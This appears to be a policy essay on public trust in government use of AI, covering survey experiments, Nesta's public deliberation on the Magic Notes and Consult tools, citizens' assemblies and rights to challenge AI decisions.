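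People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use AI responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to pay taxes for the sheriff's tool and to share personal data with it. But this greater trust came with only 0.07 points more support for the plan itself (2.84 compared with 2.76), and both figures lean slightly towards opposition.

The sheriff's advantage came mostly from Republicans, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Many sheriffs are Republicans, and some respondents may have expressed a view of the agency that had little to do with AI. Biały and colleagues found in their review that people often use trust in an institution as a proxy for confidence in its AI.

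Hearing that the agency lacked the necessary expertise had no detectable effect, and participants still trusted the agency they liked more. This is worrying because an agency without that expertise is more likely to make mistakes with the tool. Participants may have assumed that the agency would hire someone with the expertise, or they may not have known how much the tool requires. The experiment predates ChatGPT and concerned predictive tools, so people might react differently to a chatbot that answers questions from crime victims.

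### Promises about safeguards

Governments often respond to distrust by promising that their AI will be lawful, fair and under human control. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, tested such promises in two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read about three federal projects to find potholes, predict tax fraud, and track crowds through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy and about how the programs reached their decisions.

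Some participants then read about a safeguard. In the first experiment, the safeguards included supervision by independent data lawyers, a promise that every decision would be explainable, and limits on the data the government would use. In the second, the government promised that trained civil servants would evaluate the program's results before any final decision, that it would check projects for discrimination, or that a tamper-proof record would show who had looked at the data.

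None of these measures made much difference. The promises about discrimination and data security may have had a slight positive effect in the second experiment, but the result was not robust. People's existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy trusted and supported the projects less, while those who trusted the government or AI were more willing to share their data. One participant said the state had withheld benefits because a computer had mixed up one of their dates with their mother's.

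The weak effect of human oversight is surprising because people often ask for it, and participants who discussed Magic Notes, an AI note-taking tool for social workers, demanded it. But even a careless agency can easily promise oversight, so people who distrust the government have little reason to believe it when it says that officials will check the computer's work. Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed campaign groups, which tended to judge new projects by past failures and paid little attention to each project's safeguards.

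The experiments tested a few sentences about projects that most participants would never encounter, so they don't show that safeguards are useless. A safeguard that prevents a scandal may protect trust for years without raising the trust people report in surveys, because people don't hear about the mistakes it prevented.

### Faster service and less control

Practical benefits increase trust more than assurances about ethics do, but they also have a drawback. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had about 1,200 people in Britain read three descriptions of public services, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some descriptions, officials did the work as they do now, while in others AI did routine tasks and brought clear benefits, such as greater efficiency.

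Reading about the benefits raised the average score for trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased agreement with statements about losing control, such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control", by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

Other versions kept the benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks: the state would come to depend on AI and lose its human expertise, people might be unable to challenge a decision, or nobody could see how the system reached its decision. In all of these versions, trust was lower than when human officials did the work. The feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4, and between 66 and 71 percent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

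Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which a government wins trust with quicker services, uses AI more widely as a result, and then loses trust as people notice how hard the system is to question or replace. They base this forecast on how people reacted to reading a few paragraphs. People who had used a fast and accurate tax service for five years might be less alarmed, or they might be more alarmed if an appeal had gone wrong.

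The two experiments are not a fair comparison of warnings and reassurances, although warnings seem to affect people far more. The Belgian participants had all just read experts' doubts, so the safeguards had to restore trust that the text had already damaged. The British participants read about risks with no remedy. Researchers could combine the two in one experiment by telling some people that they might be unable to challenge an AI decision, and telling others that they could appeal to a human official within two weeks. If the second group felt much more in control, a right of appeal would be more useful to an agency than another statement of principles.

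### Raising trust and deserving it

Trustworthiness means deserving trust, usually by being competent and honest and caring about the people affected. An institution can gain trust without becoming more trustworthy, and people may not notice when it does become more trustworthy.

Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any kind of explanation increased people's trust in an algorithm's recommendation. They suggest that people may appreciate the effort to explain. If so, even a vague explanation could raise trust in a bad recommendation, leaving the people who received it worse off.

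Smith, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *How to Demonstrate Trustworthy Use of AI in Public Services*, advise public bodies to concentrate on being trustworthy and showing it, because they can control their own conduct but not other people's trust. The paper's example is Revenue NSW, which collects fines and taxes in the Australian state of New South Wales. The agency automated its orders to take unpaid fines from people's bank accounts. The number of orders rose from 6,905 in 2010 to 1.6 million in 2018, though only 2 percent succeeded, and many affected people who could not afford to pay. The state's ombudsman found that removing human judgment from the process was unlawful.

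In 2018 the agency introduced a machine-learning tool that estimates which debtors are vulnerable, using more than 20 facts such as age, the amount owed and any known time in prison. When the tool flags someone, it stops the automatic order, and a caseworker contacts the person to discuss alternatives to paying. If the flag is wrong, the main consequence is an unnecessary phone call. If the tool misses a vulnerable person, the agency may still take money from their account, but a separate rule protects a minimum balance whether or not the tool flags them.

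Smith and colleagues attribute the tool's acceptance to six practices, including openness about problems, thorough testing, advice from a wide range of people, and leaving decisions to staff. A government review in 2021 checked the tool against the state's ethics policy and cited it as a good example. But the researchers chose this case because it had gone well. They mostly interviewed people who had built, run or overseen the tool, and did not measure whether debtors trusted it.

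An outsider needs evidence that would look different if the institution were doing badly. The table gives examples for a hospital that uses AI to draft letters.

| What the hospital says | What outsiders could check |
| --- | --- |
| The tool is accurate | Error rates from an independent test, for AI-drafted and human-written letters |
| A person checks every letter | The share of deliberately planted errors that staff catch |
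| Patients can complain | The number of complaints, how many succeed and how long they take |
| We are open about AI | A public list of tools, suppliers and tasks |

To test how well staff check the AI tool's drafts, the hospital could put 100 known mistakes into them, count how many the staff find, and remove the rest before the letters go out. If the tool makes a mistake in 4 percent of its drafts, and staff find 70 of the planted mistakes and miss the tool's own at the same 30 percent rate, about 1.2 percent of letters would reach patients with an error. At 100,000 letters a year, that is 1,200. Patients' groups could compare this with the error rate when doctors wrote the letters themselves, and could ask the hospital to repeat the test the next year.

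Independent tests are much stronger evidence than an institution's own assurances. Suppose a patients' group thinks a tool is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an outside tester passes 90 percent of safe tools and 20 percent of unsafe ones. A pass should raise the group's confidence that the tool is safe from 50 percent to 82 percent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20)).

Most patients will never read a hospital's error report. They depend on doctors, journalists and patients' groups to read it for them, so the hospital needs to give those people full access and let them publish what they find. Researchers could test whether the trust is deserved by showing people genuine reports, some with good results and some with bad. If a bad report raised trust as much as a good one, patients would be responding to the hospital's openness, not to how often its letters were wrong.

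## Public deliberation before deployment

Patients' groups can check a hospital's error rates only once the hospital is using the tool, and by then it has usually signed a contract. A public body could instead ask people to examine a tool before it buys the tool. An ordinary poll would work poorly for this because few people know what an AI note-taker does or how it goes wrong. Deliberative polling, which the American political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, polls a broadly representative group as its members learn about a question and discuss it.

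Nesta, the British foundation that polled the public on AI in different services, adapted the method to individual AI tools in 2025. In *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision*, Kathy Peach, director of Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence, argues that the technology might be ready for public services but the "social license" to use it is missing. She thinks people's fears turn into practical criticism once they know more about a particular tool.

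### From technical assessment to label

In Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process*, an independent AI expert first checks the tool against a standard list of risks, such as inaccuracy, unfair results, loss of privacy and deliberate manipulation of the model. The expert relies on pilot results and technical documents, many of them from the tool's developer. This assessment determines what the public will hear about the tool.

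Nesta then makes short videos. The ones that explain AI and its general risks are the same for every tool. For the videos about the tool itself, Nesta's staff, an AI expert and the developer review the scripts for accuracy and balance.

Groups of about eight people meet a facilitator for three and a half hours, online or around a table with tablets. They first answer questions about their attitudes to AI, then watch general videos. Next they learn how the public service works now and what the tool would change, and discuss its benefits, its risks and possible safeguards. The nine discussions last 5 to 12 minutes each, for a total of 45 to 108 minutes.

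Each person votes on a series of five-point scales. Nesta combines "agree" with "strongly agree" in its results, so the published figures don't separate mild agreement from strong agreement.

Finally, Nesta publishes a short label with the votes, the main concerns and its advice, and a full report that includes the developer's response. The label covers only the tool in its current form. If the developer removed the human check, or extended the tool to recommend who should receive care, Nesta would require a new assessment. This limit is close to the consultants' idea of a social license for "specific purposes".

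### The Magic Notes pilot

Magic Notes, made by the British company Beam, records and transcribes a social worker's meeting with a client. A language model, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time of the pilot, then summarises the transcript. The social worker corrects the summary before it enters the official record.

Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* reports on 18 sessions held between 22 September and 5 October 2025. Thirteen sessions involved 101 members of the public, and five involved 36 people receiving social care. Of the members of the public who took part, 83 percent felt positive about social workers using the AI tool, 74 percent thought its benefits outweighed its risks, and 72 percent were comfortable with the level of risk. Of the people receiving care, 75 percent felt positive.

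Their approval came with conditions. When Nesta asked the public to pick up to three safeguards, 89 percent chose human oversight. Several groups doubted that overworked social workers would keep checking the summaries, and wanted managers or outside auditors to make random spot checks. People also wanted:

- social workers to explain the tool and ask permission every time they use it
- a clear alternative for clients who refuse, and caution in cases involving abuse or people who may be unable to consent
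- continuing staff training and long-term monitoring of the tool's effects
- the time saved to go towards shorter waits or better care.

One participant, a manager, saw how easily an employer could break the last condition: "I would give them an extra 5 cases."

Beam replied that many social workers who can't record a meeting dictate their notes to Magic Notes afterwards. Dictation would satisfy a client who objects to being recorded, but not one who objects to AI handling the details of their life. A council would need to ask whether a client objects to the recording or to the use of AI.

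### The Consult pilot

Nesta had tried the process a few months earlier on Consult, which the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) built to sort the public's responses to government consultations into themes for officials to review. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports the votes of 144 people, who were much less enthusiastic than the Magic Notes participants.

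| View after discussion | Magic Notes, public (%) | Consult (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive about the tool's use | 83 | 60 |
| It will benefit the service | 86 | 67 |
| Benefits outweigh risks | 74 | 45 |
| Comfortable with the level of risk | 72 | 42 |

At least 15 percent of the Consult participants must have felt positive about the tool without agreeing that its benefits outweighed its risks. A minister and an opponent could therefore both cite the results accurately, the minister quoting the 60 percent who liked Consult and the opponent quoting the 42 percent who were comfortable with its risks.

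More than three quarters of participants were still concerned that someone could manipulate the model, even after hearing what i.AI planned to do about it. They also worried about its environmental impact, its handling of slang and sarcasm, and the government's reliance on an American company. i.AI promised to test other models and to have people try to manipulate the tool. It also said that a recent consultation had cost less than £240 in model fees.

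The difference between the pilots may come partly from the services. Only 13 percent of the Magic Notes participants were satisfied with social care, while 27 percent of the Consult participants were satisfied with consultations. People who are dissatisfied with a service have more reason to welcome help. Magic Notes also came with results from more than 50 council pilots. But before the sessions, 46 percent of its participants, including the care users, already trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly, compared with 34 percent in the Consult pilot, so some of the difference between the pilots probably reflects who took part.

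### How far the votes can be trusted

If the 100 members of the public who answered the main Magic Notes question were a random sample, the margin of error for 83 percent would be

1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.074

or about 7 percentage points. That still leaves a large majority in favour. However, people voted after talking to each other, so members of the same group may have given similar answers, and 13 groups of like-minded people tell us less than 100 people who never met. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*), where *m* is the group size and *r* is the correlation between members' answers. With groups of eight and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the margin rises to almost 10 points.

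Nesta found no statistically significant differences between the votes of care users and the public. But with only 36 care users, the 8-point gap in positive feeling would have had to be about twice as large to be significant. The two groups may well disagree, and care users are the people whose lives are recorded in the notes.

The sample was not random either. A recruitment agency found people willing to spend an afternoon discussing AI for £70 or £90. About 22 percent of participants lived in the North East of England, which has roughly 4 percent of the UK's population, and Nesta's regional breakdown lists nobody from Wales or Northern Ireland. Nesta acknowledges that the participants started out relatively trusting. Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that 40 percent of people in Nesta's national poll trusted the public sector to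 use AI responsibly, although Nesta's guide for managers gives 23 percent for a similar statement.

Trust rose from 46 to 58 percent during the Magic Notes sessions, a net gain of about 16 people, and from 34 to 45 percent during the Consult sessions. Nesta worded the trust question the same way before and after. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of civic technology projects, lists a 12-point rise in comfort with AI in public services among the Consult participants. But Nesta describes no control group, so the rises could come from the discussion, the videos, or goodwill towards an organisation that had just paid participants for their opinions.

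The before-and-after questions about risk did not match. People first rated their concern about AI tools in general, and later their concern about Magic Notes, after hearing how Beam dealt with each risk. Concern fell below 50 percent for every risk, and Beam credited its safeguards. But even without them, people might have worried less about a note-taker than about AI in general.

To separate these explanations, Nesta could randomly assign some recruits to answer both questionnaires without attending, some to watch the videos without discussing them, and the rest to attend a full session. If trust changed as much among those who only watched the videos as among those who attended, discussion would have added little to that change, though it might still produce better advice.

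### Who informed the participants

Much of what participants learned about Magic Notes came from its maker, Beam. Nesta discloses that the information was based mainly on users' own reports, from surveys and interviews in council pilots, and on tests by Beam's engineers. Beam also reviewed the scripts, which is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but Nesta does not mention inviting a critic of the tool to review them too. The pilots' finding that 93 percent of social workers valued Magic Notes and wanted to keep using it strongly influenced the discussions.

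According to Nesta, staff from Beam and i.AI sat on the project's advisory group, alongside people from the NHS and Microsoft Research. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, funded the project. It is unlikely to have wanted a flattering result, but independent evidence about the tool is still lacking.

More independent evidence came about four months later, in February 2026, when the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of AI note-takers in social work. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute's researcher Parker (2026) says the study shows both the tools' promise and the need to test them properly. The institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, and almost all reported real benefits. But councils were evaluating efficiency rather than the effect on people receiving care, according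 to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. The institute described current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch", as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

Some official records contained false warnings that a person had suicidal thoughts, according to a summary of the research by CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group. The study covered note-takers in general, so it does not establish that Magic Notes made these mistakes. But a false warning of suicide could affect decisions about someone's care or their children, and is much more alarming than the phrase "accuracy problems" suggests. Nesta could test how much the study's findings affect the vote by showing them to half of a new set of groups. If the vote fell from 83 percent to 60 percent in those groups, the original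 result depended heavily on people not knowing about the findings.

### No tool has failed yet

Nesta has reported on two tools, both with favourable results. It invites developers to submit tools, and those that expect a hostile reception are unlikely to volunteer. The two results therefore can't show whether the process would stop a tool that the public rejects. A program that predicts which parents will neglect their children would be a harder test than a note-taking tool.

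Nesta also sets no pass mark. Participants rate how they feel about a tool and whether they agree with statements about it, and a council is free to ignore the answers. A council could bind itself by promising in advance not to buy a tool unless, say, 60 percent of participants want it. With 100 people, a result near 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the council would need a larger panel for a close decision.

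The vote on Magic Notes came too late to decide much, because more than 100 councils were already piloting the tool. Several groups told Nesta that the discussion should have come first. CARE reports that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, fewer than Nesta's figure for Magic Notes alone, so the two counts must use different dates or definitions.

Both developers accepted all the recommendations addressed to them, but Beam was already working on many of its recommendations, and several required it only to "explore" or "consider" something. Councils were responsible for meeting the public's most important conditions. For example, Beam can build a button that prompts social workers to check a summary, but only their employer can give them time to read it. Nesta's report contains no response from the councils.

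Still, the process is cheap enough to use earlier. Participants' fees for the Magic Notes pilot were about £11,000, excluding staff, venues and videos. A hundred councils could share one assessment before any of them signed a contract, and each could then consult its own care users about local arrangements.

### Citizens' assemblies and what happened next

A citizens' assembly usually has more time and considers a broader question. Organisers choose members of the public at random, adjust the selection to resemble the population, and ask them for policy recommendations.

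The Scottish government set up a citizens' assembly in 2019 to consider what kind of country Scotland should be. It is sometimes cited as an example of public deliberation before deployment, though it was not about AI. The assembly cost about £1 million, and its 100 members produced 60 recommendations, according to The Herald. Ministers then promised to make such assemblies a regular part of Scottish politics (Scottish Legal News, *Scottish government commits to citizens’ assemblies*).

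The Scottish deliberation on AI, which the University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) calls a stakeholder assembly, was a one-day event in Edinburgh on 26 March 2026. Its 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. Participants at each of the 13 tables proposed three actions, and facilitators grouped the proposals. The university then wrote the recommendations, which it says are not a verbatim record of what participants produced.

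Participants at several tables independently asked for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. The university's version of the recommendation names the university as the assembly's partner, which gives it an interest in the idea. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* directs the proposal to the UK government. Neither that government nor Scotland's appears to have set one up, and Scotland had already published its AI strategy for 2026 to 2031 when the recommendations came out in May. O'Sullivan (2026), in *'We need to take the public with us on AI'*, reports that Scotland's public finance minister, Hannah Mary Goodlad, told a conference in November that "we need to take the public with us on AI". This is a weaker promise than letting the public help decide the direction.

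Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in 2025. Its 40 members met for four days and wrote 20 proposals, according to EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended one in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair). For that recommendation to change policy, the assembly would have to be held and its proposals adopted.

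Taiwan offers the clearest example of public deliberation affecting policy. According to the Fabian Society, a British think tank, about 450 citizens met online for an afternoon in March 2024, with AI helping to run the discussion, and recommended rules against online disinformation that eventually became law. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital affairs minister, had introduced this form of assembly. Having a minister who wanted an answer may have mattered more than the event's length or design, since even four days of discussion have no effect if nobody in power intends to use the results.

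### The right to challenge a decision

Even a well-run assembly can't consent to a mistake on behalf of the person harmed by it. Suppose Magic Notes wrongly records that a mother has thought about suicide, and her social worker misses the error. Although 83 percent of a panel liked the tool, she still needs to learn that the note exists and have it corrected, and any decision that relied on it needs to be reconsidered.

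Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even an accurate system can lack legitimacy if people can't see who made its rules or question what it does to them. He draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say and a neutral authority has given them an explanation they can understand.

Abiri asks for an easy way to challenge a decision, an impartial review, and a remedy that fixes the problem. For these to work, reviewers need access to the system's records, deadlines should be short and public, and an agency's silence should not count as a refusal. Abiri also wants agencies to publish the results of appeals and change their rules when the same mistake recurs.

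The mother's case shows how ordinary administrative choices can defeat this right. Councils typically delete Magic Notes recordings after 30 to 60 days. If she first sees the note after three months, the best evidence of what she said will be gone. Several of Nesta's groups wanted councils to keep recordings longer for this reason, while other people valued the privacy of deletion. Sending each client the summary within a week would protect both interests better than keeping every recording for years. Care users in the pilot suggested sharing notes with them, and Beam says it is exploring a secure website where they could read their notes.

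*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that gaps between laws and regulators will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. The committee also found that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Witnesses to its inquiry wanted the public involved in decisions about AI but said this must be backed by powerful means of redress, according to Computer Weekly.

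*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, in Professional Social Work Magazine, reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in AI-written notes. Human oversight is the public's favourite safeguard, but it may leave overworked employees to take the blame for a tool that the council chose and a company built.

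Participants in other deliberations have also asked for enforcement, not just discussion. In 2024, 40 people in Liverpool and Cambridge discussed AI in public services and called for independent regulators with the power to prevent misuse, according to *AI Public Dialogues* from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge.

A right to complain helps only people who discover the harm and have the energy to pursue it. Suppose councils produce 100,000 AI-drafted notes a year and 1 percent contain a serious error. If one in ten of the people affected notices, and half of those complain, the councils will hear about 50 of the 1,000 errors. They would have to find the others through random audits. Appeals also come too late to prevent a bad purchase, and they do little about harms spread thinly over many people, such as a gradual loss of skill among social workers.

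Consultation is better suited to those problems. It can set limits before a council has spent money and become reluctant to stop. Abiri himself sees a place for citizen panels if they credibly represent the public, their materials are open to review, and the institution must either adopt their advice or explain why not. Without that duty, he warns, consultation becomes ceremonial. Appeals can be ceremonial too. He notes that Meta's Oversight Board can make content decisions fairer without justifying the company's power to make the rules.

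For a tool that is already running, redress seems more urgent than deliberation, since people may be living with its mistakes now. Years of public protest did not end Robodebt's central method, but a court challenge did. Deliberation is more useful before a purchase, when nobody yet has a decision to appeal. A council could also combine the two by bringing a panel back after a year, showing it the complaints, corrections and audit results, and promising to suspend the tool if the panel no longer accepts the risk.
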